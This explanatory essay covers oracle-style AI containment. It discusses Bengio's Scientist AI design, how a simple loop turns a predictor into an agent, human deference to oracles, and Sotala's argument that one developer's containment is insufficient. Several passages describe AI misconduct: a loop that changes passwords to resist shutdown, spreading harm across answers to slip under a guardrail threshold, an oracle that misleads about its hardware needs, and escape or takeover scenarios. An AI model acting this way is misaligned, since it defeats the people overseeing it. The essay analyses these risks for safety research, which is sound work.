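To estimate the probability of an outcome, y, in a situation, x, it averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(y | x, T)

Suppose people in a town fall ill, and the cause is either a polluted well or a food supplier. The system starts by giving each theory a probability of 50%. The pattern of cases has a probability of 30% if the well is to blame and 10% if the supplier is, so the probabilities of the theories become 75% and 25%. The mayor asks whether closing the well will end the outbreak within a week. The chance of this is 80% under the well theory and 20% under the supplier theory, so the system answers 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, or 65%. A system that considered only the more likely theory would answer 80%, which is overconfident.

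No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network must learn to approximate the result. The training objective has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it. They therefore predict that Scientist AI would become safer with scale, unlike current systems, which become more prone to deception as they scale, according to evidence they cite.

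The 2026 paper describes the design's central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, a process called epistemic contextualisation separates facts in the data from things that people have said. A direct measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, the data could record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", but they would not present the claim as a fact.

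This step is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up human motives. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would, including text in which people lie or beg for their lives. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI assurance that discusses the design, links such imitation to cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AIs. With contextualised data, the Predictor has to estimate why someone wrote a plea for mercy, and is not rewarded for writing a similar plea itself.

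For every recorded claim, the system must include "this claim is true" among the possible explanations of why someone made it. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what people would say about it. The design does not start from an existing language model, because that model's tendency to imitate would carry over.

A component called the Explainer helps with harder questions. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each step, and the system combines these estimates into an answer. People can inspect the steps as well as the final number.

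Ordinary code, called the scaffold, determines what to ask the Predictor and what to do with the results. Any agency the whole system needs belongs in this code, where people can read it.

### Why its designers expect no agency to emerge

Bengio and colleagues trace hidden goals to training that rewards a system for the effects of its outputs. They require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it can favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data. Developers can record any effects its answers have on the world and use that record to train a successor, but not to adjust or select the current version. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running scheme harder to sustain.

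One illustration is a number that moves one step up or down at a time. If the published forecast gives a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A forecaster could therefore steer the number towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. These forecasts would be self-fulfilling, so rewarding accuracy would not prevent the steering.

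Consequence-invariance rules out the steering forecaster by requiring forecasts to stay the same if up and down trade places. A forecaster that gives a 75% chance of moving up from 5 must also give a 75% chance of moving down from −5. The steering forecaster fails because it gives a 75% chance of moving up from both positions. But a forecaster that steers towards zero passes, since zero is its own mirror image. The protection is therefore incomplete and depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

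Even with this kind of training, chance could produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

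They argue that R is tiny because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated errors. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the same harm in answer after answer while remaining accurate elsewhere. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that favours such a pattern. These are plausibility arguments, and the paper does not measure either number, so the theorem shows only what would follow if both were small.

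### Objections and the state of the evidence

The 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* drew detailed criticism when its summary appeared under the same title on a discussion forum. One commenter thought the proposal distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. He pointed out that a network he trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess-playing agent as soon as someone used its classifications to choose moves.

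Another commenter replied that agency comes in degrees and depends on the training signal. At one extreme, developers might train a system on a company's share price while it takes many actions per second for several years. A competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other extreme, the signal depends only on the system's outputs, not on their effects. An agent could still emerge by accident, but the commenter saw no reason to think this equally likely in both cases. The critic agreed that there was a spectrum and that the proposal pointed in a promising direction, but still doubted that its safeguards would hold for superhuman systems.

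The critic also argued that several world models might fit the data equally well and give different answers to questions that nobody can check. A superintelligent system could choose between them without anyone noticing. The ideal version of Scientist AI makes no such choice, because it averages over all the theories, and the prior and the data determine the result. But a real neural network only approximates this average, and a hidden preference could shape its errors. The 2026 theorem addresses this possibility only if C and R are small.

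A third commenter made a comparison that bears on whether R is small. Instead of training a network, developers could set its internal values at random, repeatedly, until one version fit the data. He did not think anyone would consider this safer. Random selection removes any bias that training introduces, so C would be 1, and safety would depend entirely on how rare dangerous Predictors are among accurate ones. Nobody has measured how rare they are among highly capable networks.

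The same commenter asked how much the design would reduce performance. If agency helps a system make discoveries, a less agentic system may need more computing power to match a more agentic one, and the extra power could make agency more likely again. He thought experiments might be necessary to find the overall effect.

Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it internally represents as true. The Explainer helps when the system can put its reasons into words, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain other representations that never appear in an explanation.

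Experiments have not yet settled these questions. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualisation but provides no complete algorithm. It suggests training an existing language model further with the new method, which could give early evidence of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation developing Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA. LawZero planned to use them to train and evaluate core components at scale.

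### Turning answers into actions

Even if Scientist AI worked exactly as intended, other people could use it to build an agent. Bengio's team describes the method in the forum version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*: someone asks what to do to achieve a goal, acts on the answer and feeds the resulting observations back into the system. The Predictor returns only probabilities, so this takes a short program around it, which repeats five steps:

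1. The program stores a goal, G, and a log, h, of everything that has happened so far.
2. It obtains a list of possible actions, for instance from an ordinary language model.
3. For each action, a, it asks the Predictor for the probability of reaching G, given the log, if someone takes that action.
4. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
5. It adds the result to the log and returns to step 2.

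The program chooses the action a that maximises Q(G | h, do(a)), where Q is the Predictor's estimate and do(a) means that someone carries out a.

Suppose a company wants its website to be online at the end of the month, and a program carries out whichever plan the Predictor rates most likely to achieve this. The Predictor estimates a 93% chance if the company adds a backup server, and 97% if the program changes the administrators' passwords so that nobody can shut the site down. Both estimates may be accurate. The program chooses the second plan and locks out the staff. This is the resistance to shutdown that researchers fear from agents, but the Predictor has no preference for staying online. The behaviour comes from combining accurate predictions with a rule that always selects the highest estimate.

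The loop also makes the system persistent. The Predictor itself remembers nothing between questions, but the log serves as the system's memory. If an employee manages to restore the old passwords, this is logged, and the next round of questions takes it into account.

Commenters on the 2025 proposal disagreed about how much of this danger arises whenever people follow an oracle's advice. One argued that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as someone acts on its answers. Another replied that an agent selects its outputs to bring about a result, even if people try to prevent it, while an ideal oracle gives the same true answer whatever its readers intend to do. On this view, following a single plan is much less worrying than running a loop. Another participant noted that the difference narrows when people copy answers straight into machines, for example by asking an oracle for code and installing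 it in a robot.

Because of conversion, nobody can tell from the model alone whether a system is contained. Two companies could run identical copies of the Predictor, one for a panel of doctors who read its estimates and the other inside a loop that controls a factory. Every test of the model would give the same results for both. To judge whether either copy is contained, an inspector would need to know who can send it questions, what receives its answers, and whether the effects of those answers return to it as new questions.

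### Whether Scientist AI would resist conversion

The Predictor would not resist being turned into an agent. Its designers want it to have no stake in what its answers cause, which would leave it no reason to deceive an honest user or refuse a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system, and their proof does not cover misuse or the safety of such systems.

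Their design includes a guardrail, a separate check that uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm more likely. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. This would block some uses of the loop, such as a request for the next step in building a weapon. It would be less effective against unspecified harms. In the website example, the guardrail would block the new passwords only if its designers had listed locking out administrators as a harm.

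A loop can also spread a harm over many answers. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the harm occurs. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 50 answers adds 0.09. No single answer reaches the threshold, but together they add 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90 and would raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the total risk over a series of answers. However, even for a perfect Predictor with this guardrail, their argument assumes that the total risk would stay within that limit.

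Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. In a LessWrong post that he has since called out of date, Steve Byrnes argued that an oracle still offers some protection compared with a restricted agent, because a rogue employee could delete the code that makes an agent ask for permission but would need to do more work to turn an oracle into an agent. He guessed that this barrier was probably not very high and would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it.

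For Scientist AI, the additional work is to write the five-step program and find a source of possible actions. A developer that keeps the Predictor on its own computers can limit how many questions each customer sends and look for the repeated pattern of questions that a loop produces. It would lose this control if someone stole or published the model. For this reason, Bengio's team calls for security measures and legal restrictions on how people use Scientist AI, in addition to technical guardrails.

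## How a contained oracle acts through the people who use it

People can turn an oracle's answers into actions as reliably as a program can. If the staff of a planning office approve every recommendation an oracle makes, the office behaves much like the five-step loop around the Predictor, even though a person signs each decision. This problem can arise even if there is only one developer, however well that developer contains the oracle.

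### How advice gains authority

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected oracles to become authorities, and thought the people formally in charge might lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify what an oracle told them. Sotala added in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that this was particularly likely once the system had worked for a while and earned a reputation for being trustworthy.

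Suppose a city's engineers ask an oracle whether each proposed building is structurally sound. At first they repeat every calculation themselves. After a year of finding almost no mistakes, the city sensibly moves most of them to other work. Then one of the remaining engineers disagrees with an answer. Say the oracle is right 99% of the time, she is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The oracle is right and she is wrong in 9.9% of cases (0.99 × 0.1), while she is right and the oracle is wrong in 0.9% (0.01 × 0.9). When they disagree, the oracle is therefore right 11 times out of 12, so her manager can reasonably question whether she should ever overrule it.

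Fear of blame also encourages people to defer to an oracle. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an observation by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that modern bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter, because using their own judgement would expose them to blame for mistakes. Following an oracle would protect them even better. An engineer whose building collapses after she overruled the oracle has to defend herself alone, whereas if she followed it, she did what everyone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* compares computers with guns, noting that nobody can seriously blame a gun for a death, but blaming a computer is just plausible enough to be tempting. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which concentrates on military software, warns that such systems may also weaken their users' sense of responsibility,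 and that the problem gets worse when users see the software as a legitimate authority.

Another of Sotala and Yampolskiy's examples is a robot that locates enemy snipers and points them out to soldiers. Soldiers who trust the robot are in effect carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger.

The engineer's 11-in-12 figure assumes that the oracle's mistakes are accidental. An oracle with the goal of getting more computing power could answer questions about buildings correctly for years and mislead people only when they asked how much hardware it needed. People could not use its excellent record on buildings to judge its answers about hardware. By then the oracle might also be hard to correct. The 2012 design relies on operators being able to reset it, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that resetting it may become impossible once people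 depend on it.

### What doctors did with APACHE

Sotala and Yampolskiy use APACHE, a program for intensive-care units, to illustrate how a program can gain authority. They cite Friedman and Kahn, who warned in 1992 that as doctors trusted APACHE more, acting automatically on its recommendations might become common practice and challenging them might become difficult, until its recommendations in effect determined clinical decisions.

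The available evidence on how hospitals use such programs does not support this prediction. APACHE stands for Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation. Its fourth version uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate a patient's probability of death from measurements taken in the first 24 hours of intensive care, and from the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and treatments. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* describes it as a tool for comparing units and improving their quality. If more of a unit's patients die than APACHE predicts, the hospital has a reason to review the care they received. Hospitals can use APACHE this way without basing any individual patient's treatment on its estimate.

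A prediction program could still influence treatment through budgets, even if no doctor deferred to it. In InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, a former employee of the company behind APACHE recalls that the software gave its predictions to organisations that paid for care as well as those that provided it. An insurer could use a poor prognosis to question a patient's long stay.

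A trial of 4,804 patients at five American teaching hospitals tested whether survival forecasts change what happens to patients (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, 1995). The forecasts came from a model described in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995), which had the same lead developer as APACHE. The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors, organized by specialty, to receive the forecasts or continue as usual. Doctors who received them saw each patient's chance of surviving for every day up to six months, the likely results of resuscitation and the risk of disability. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff about what the patients wanted.

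None of the five outcomes the researchers hoped to improve changed significantly. Doctors did not write orders against resuscitation any earlier or more often. The time patients spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death was 0.97 times that of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). The forecasts seem to have made little difference to doctors' decisions.

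A forecast, however, leaves the doctor more to decide than a recommendation does. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 40% chance of living for six months still has to choose a treatment. If an oracle recommended the treatment, the doctor would only have to accept or refuse it. The model was also new, so it had no long record of success that would lead doctors to trust it.

Rules about who decides matter too. *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients* describes a hospital where at least two senior intensive-care doctors had to agree with the patient or next of kin before anyone withdrew life support. They considered the predicted chance of survival alongside the patient's wishes, the state of the organs and the likely quality of life.

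Fischer, Brothers and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine*, discuss the Riyadh Intensive Care Program's controversial algorithm for predicting deaths, nicknamed the "death computer". More generally, they object to programs that find patterns in large data sets without modelling how the body works. A doctor who cannot evaluate a prediction can only follow it or ignore it, and they call that choice arbitrary. A superintelligent oracle would make this problem much worse than a logistic regression does, since statisticians can at least inspect the regression's inputs and weights.

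### Arguments from a machine

APACHE returns a probability, while a chatbot can also argue for its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI model instructed to persuade them or a person trying to do the same, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

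The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. In the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

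The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner's claims were false.

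An oracle's owners could apply this result by keeping its answers short and slow. But short answers give readers fewer reasons to check, and the restricted models were still about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

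These experiments are not much like the decisions an official makes. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with only a pound at stake. An engineer who has to approve a building can look up a claim or ask a colleague, and she can lose her job if she gets it wrong. The models were also trying to change people's minds, whereas an oracle's users ask it for information. Sotala and Yampolskiy were worried about deference to a machine with a good record, and the experiments provide little evidence about that because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine. The results do suggest that a system without such a record can be very persuasive if it aims to be.

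The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate follow-up to the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, they found no detectable effect on a new donation. But fading is little help if someone signed a contract or started a war on the day of the conversation.

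### Answers that serve the person asking

Even an oracle that has no aims of its own and never misleads anyone would tell a general which officers were likely to oppose a coup, or tell a company which of its rival's suppliers were close to bankruptcy. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that general AI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it. An oracle could give them that power through accurate advice alone.

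Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised this concern about the oracle's owners in 2012. They proposed that the owners publish their questions in advance and that people vote on which ones to ask. Publication would let others object before the oracle answers, which matters because nobody can unlearn an answer. It would also deter some questions, such as the general's, which he could hardly make public. Voting would go further by taking the choice of questions away from the owners.

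Both proposals have drawbacks. A question about weaknesses in a power grid's software may be legitimate, but publishing it would show attackers where to look. A majority might vote for questions that help it at a minority's expense. Voters could also miss a question's purpose if someone split it into parts, for example by asking separately about a supplier's debts, its shipping routes and its bank. And the rules would bind the owners only if someone else controlled access to the machine.

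Yampolskiy proposed a different rule, described in his survey with Sotala. People would ask only "safe questions", which a human could answer without a superintelligence's help. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments could ask which to test first. She could have found the better one anyway, so Yampolskiy argued that the oracle speeds up the work without changing the final outcome.

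This rule helps against a deceptive oracle, because people can eventually check the answer. It helps much less against a malicious user. A competent chemist could work out how to make many poisons without assistance, so the rule would count a request for one of those recipes as safe. Speed can also matter, for instance if one of two armies gets a year's worth of planning in an afternoon.

The company that supplies an oracle may gain power even if everyone has equal access to the oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about persuasive AI, whose suppliers could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An oracle's supplier could do something similar by choosing which questions the oracle will answer.

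### Dangerous answers and the skill to use them

A dangerous answer is most useful to someone who can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

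The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no chatbots (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

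Other measures suggest that the chatbots gave some help. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

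In the trial, the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, the chemicals needed for an experiment. Over the eight weeks, the people using the chatbots became less convinced that they helped, while the people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Failed experiments may have corrected the users' trust, which nothing in a 14-minute political conversation could do. If so, people would be most likely to trust an oracle too much on questions whose answers take years to prove wrong.

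The result is only weak reassurance about dangerous answers. Developers have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025, and a capable oracle would not get the sequences wrong. It might also anticipate a beginner's mistakes and explain how to avoid them. The trial did not include experienced biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and might need only the information.

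### What institutions could do

An institution can keep its judgement independent by having an engineer write down her answer before she reads the oracle's, so that she cannot adjust hers to match. Checking a case this way takes as much work as having no oracle, so the city has to choose which cases to check. If it checks a random 5%, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 bad answers, which is useful against a recurring fault. But a single disastrous answer would have a 95% chance of going unchecked. The city should check every case in which a mistake could kill many people and use random checks for the rest.

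Sotala and Yampolskiy list further checks from the 2012 paper. Operators could mix in questions whose answers they already know, or ask several systems the same question and compare the replies. Test questions work only if the oracle cannot recognise them, and comparison works best if the systems do not share data or designs that would lead them to the same mistake. Deliberate errors could also test the staff. Airport security software already tests screeners in the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether they notice.

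When an answer is hard to check, people can make decisions they can undo. A city could try new traffic rules in one district, or let them expire after a year unless the council renews them. A waiting period between the advice and the decision might also weaken the effect of a persuasive answer, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured the fading only after months, so their results do not show how much a week would help. For decisions that nobody can undo, the rule on withdrawing life support is a reasonable model because it requires several people to agree, including one who speaks for the person who will bear the consequences.

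Limits on who may ask are harder to get right. Opening the oracle to everyone makes misuse more likely, while restricting it to a few people gives them the power that worried Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. One way to reduce this conflict is to separate the people who ask questions from those who approve them. Police often need a judge's permission to tap a telephone, and they can seek it in secret. A court could similarly rule on questions too dangerous to publish, keep a record of each one, and look for series of requests that seem harmless individually but are harmful together. The owners could publish all other questions.

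These measures all take time. An army that skips them and acts on its oracle's advice will move faster than one that waits for a second opinion, and its opponents will be under pressure to skip them too.

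## The argument that one developer's containment is not enough

However well one developer contains its oracle and checks its answers, another can put an equally capable system in charge of a company or an army. Set out step by step, Kaj Sotala's argument about this danger has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Containing an AI system protects people only from that system.
2. Several developers will be able to build systems of comparable ability.
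3. Some of these developers will have reasons to release theirs.
4. One released system may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore, solving the problem of containment does not by itself make the world safe.

Sotala put the argument together over several years and never published it as a list. He claimed more in some versions than in others.

### How the argument developed

The 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy contains an early version of this argument. They point out that an AI is more useful to its creators if it is free to act, so it is unlikely that every developer will accept constraints that make its system less useful. They also expect an oracle's owners to be tempted to turn it into an agent, which they consider relatively easy. They conclude that oracles could be a useful stepping stone towards safe agents but are not a solution on their own.

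The survey deals mainly with developers who are tempted to release their own oracles. In a 2016 blog post, Sotala wrote that cautious researchers who contain their AI may do only limited good if another group later builds one and deliberately releases it. This problem is harder because the first group can resist every temptation and still be in danger. He concluded that containment would not be enough even if people knew that it worked.

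The post was part of a series in which Sotala answered a common criticism of AI risk, that a catastrophe would need a long chain of events, such as an escape followed by a rapid and undetected rise to power. He replied that any one of several separate routes could be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the EA Forum, explains that a disaster that needs several conditions at once is at most as likely as the least likely condition. If any one of several conditions is enough, the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely one. Better containment blocks only the first of Sotala's three routes to an autonomous AI: escape, deliberate release, and a contained system whose advice people follow automatically.

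He expanded the argument in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. His summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists five reasons for releasing a system: economic or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical beliefs, confidence in the system's safety, and desperation. He also examines how powerful a released system would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

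In a 2018 comment on LessWrong, Sotala used oracle AI to illustrate how researchers can overlook a social problem by concentrating on a technical one. He wrote that most of the debate was about whether anyone could box a superintelligence that wanted to escape, or make it want to stay. But he argued that an AI that wants to stay in its box is "useless" if other people have reasons to let theirs out. His premises support only the weaker claim that containment has limited benefit, because it still protects people from the first developer's system, which may be the most capable in the world at the time.

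Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if one company constrained its AI so tightly that it had no freedom to act, an AI built by someone more reckless would gain control of the future. Their argument assumes more than Sotala's, which requires only that the reckless developer's AI do enormous damage.

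### What each premise needs

A laboratory that keeps a virus behind sealed doors protects its neighbours from that virus but not from a leak at another laboratory. The same reasoning applied to AI implies that containing one system protects people only from that system. This assumes that the contained system does not affect how much harm other systems do. The strongest objection is that researchers who study the sealed virus may develop a vaccine. Similarly, although containment itself does not protect people from other developers' agents, an oracle's answers might help its owners defend themselves against those agents or prevent anyone from building them in the first place.

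The premise about several developers depends on lead time, or how long the most advanced developer has before another matches its system. If the lead is short, a second system will exist before the first developer can do much about it. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom warns that publishing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could intensify competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that a general AI could spread quickly even if it was expensive to develop, because copying it would be cheap.

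The main objection to this premise is that the first developer might get so far ahead that nobody catches up. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways in which AI systems could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent: a conceptual breakthrough that lets them run on much less hardware, AI that designs ever-faster hardware, and AI that improves its own software. The last two could give one developer a lasting lead. A breakthrough that reduces the need for hardware might instead help rivals catch up, since any rival that learned of it could use it without much hardware.

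The premise about reasons to release needs only one capable developer to decide that release is worthwhile, provided that nobody stops the release. But a company that expected its system to kill everyone would also expect to lose its customers, shareholders and staff, so no profit could justify releasing it. If the danger were obvious, hardly anyone would have a reason to release the system. The premise therefore relies on developers who doubt the danger, have little to lose, or would keep the profits while other people bore most of the losses. This last group matters most for catastrophes short of extinction, because a company can survive a disaster that kills people elsewhere.

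The premise that one release may be enough depends on the largest assumptions about the technology. The released system must be capable of causing a catastrophe, it must have goals or users that lead it to do so, and everyone else must be unable to stop it in time. One objection is that other AI systems could stop it. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss proposals for a community of roughly equally intelligent AIs that would police one another. They reply that this would work only if most of the AIs had goals compatible with human values, and that a sufficiently advanced newcomer might still overcome the rest.

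Sotala also answers the objection by arguing that an AI could cause a catastrophe without what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which would enable it to dominate the world completely. Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage with ten million or more deaths. An AI would not have to be superintelligent to have such an advantage. A system that was brilliant at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else might have one, depending on the world's defences against disease. Even a catastrophe that humanity survived could weaken institutions and make it harder to prevent the next one.

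He also doubts that having more AIs would keep the peace. If two systems could each take over the world after preparing for long enough, each has a reason to act early in case the other acts first. In one of his scenarios, many weak systems turn against people despite poor chances of success, because they expect their chances to get worse if they wait.

The argument requires that several developers have comparable systems and that one release be enough to cause a catastrophe, but these conditions are in tension. If a system could go from human level to superintelligence in a week, one release would probably be enough, but the first developer might never have a rival. If the same progress took 20 years, many developers would reach similar levels, but each released system would face institutions and other AIs that had improved along with it. The argument is strongest between these extremes,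 where rivals have time to catch up but a released system can do great harm before anyone reacts. Sotala's lower threshold for catastrophe widens this range considerably, since killing ten million people takes less of an advantage than taking over the world.

Sotala's argument requires all its premises to be true, so it has the conjunctive structure that he criticised in other people's accounts of AI risk. Someone who gave each of the last three premises a 70% probability, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three are true at only 34%. But the conclusion is just that containment alone does not make the world safe, and a 34% chance that containment leaves it exposed to a catastrophe is more than enough to support that.

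### Whether earlier papers overlooked other developers

In the 2018 discussion, Sotala complained that four well-known papers on containment considered only whether it was feasible. He thought this gave readers the impression that successful containment would be enough for a good outcome. The papers were by Chalmers; Yampolskiy; Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom; and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy.

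Sotala was partly wrong about Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Their 2012 paper warns that a race between developers favours those who cut corners on safety. But it leaves the institutions that could restrain such a race out of scope, and its conclusion is about containment, accuracy and motivation. Someone who read only the conclusion would get the impression Sotala described.

Chalmers's proposal for a leakproof singularity concerns a single simulated world, and Sotala found nothing in Chalmers's paper about a second developer that doesn't contain its AI.

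In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure way to confine an AI. He claimed in the abstract only that this "might delay" harm while people benefit from the machine. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called secure long-term confinement unlikely. He does not present containment as a complete solution, but his doubts are technical, and the problem Sotala had in mind would remain even if all of them were mistaken.

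In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy treat containment as a precaution during testing, not a permanent condition for the system. They expect "prudent early AGI research teams" to test their systems before using them, and they warn that the tests themselves may be dangerous. A system might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something harmful. The word "prudent" limits the proposal to developers who want to be careful, which leaves out the ones who worried Sotala.

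Sotala's complaint is therefore fair about emphasis, but it understates how much these researchers had noticed. Another participant replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew it would be disastrous for several organisations to have one for long, and hoped that a single oracle could help its owners while they were briefly ahead. Sotala accepted that this might be true, but was frustrated that such an obvious point had not reached the public debate, where people still argued mostly about whether a box could hold a superintelligence.

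Sotala recalled seeing the point discussed in detail only in his own work, though he thought Yudkowsky had mentioned it briefly. A character named Bob raises it in Yudkowsky's dialogue about theorem proofs, and Vinge had warned about competition in 1993. Sotala added a distinction between an AI's escape and its deliberate release, and examined the reasons for deliberate release.

### A model of containment and release

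A simple calculation shows how much better containment can achieve. Suppose there are n developers, and each one releases its system with probability r. If a developer tries to contain its system instead, containment fails with probability c. A given system stays contained only if its developer does not release it and containment does not fail, which has a probability of (1 − r)(1 − c). If the developers are independent, the chance that at least one system ends up uncontained is:

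P = 1 − [(1 − r)(1 − c)]ⁿ

For example, suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of releasing their system and a 20% chance of containment failure. Each system stays contained with a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The chance that all ten stay contained is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one does not. The table shows how this result changes as containment improves. The inputs are made up for illustration, since nobody has reliable estimates.

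| Chance that containment fails (c) | At least one uncontained system if r = 5% | At least one uncontained system if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 89% |
| 2% | 51% | 18% |
| 0 | 40% | 0 |

When containment is poor, better engineering reduces risk the most. Reducing the failure rate from 20% to 2% lowers the total risk from 94% to 51%, while persuading every developer never to release a system lowers it only to 89%. This difference is a good reason not to dismiss containment research.

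Once the failure rate falls to 2%, deliberate release matters more than containment failure. Perfect containment would lower the total risk from 51% to 40%, but ending deliberate releases would lower it to 18%. Containment failure matters more only when it is the more likely of the two. If both probabilities are 5%, the total risk is 64%, and eliminating either one lowers it to 40%. Sotala's argument therefore becomes more important as engineers get better at containment.

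The risk also grows with the number of developers. If containment is perfect but each developer has a 5% chance of releasing its system, the total risk is 5% for one developer, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. To keep the total at 5% with ten developers, each would need a release probability of only about 0.5%. The risk grows over time too, because a developer that keeps its system contained this year has to decide again next year. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of release per year, the chance of at least one release within five years would be 92%.

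An uncontained system might not cause a catastrophe. If each one has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and each of ten developers has perfect containment but a 5% chance of releasing its system, the risk of catastrophe is about 5%, compared with a 40% risk of at least one release. If each uncontained system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be about 22%. People who agree about how developers will behave can therefore differ by a factor of four or more in their estimates of the danger because they disagree about what a released system would do.

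### What changes if decisions are linked

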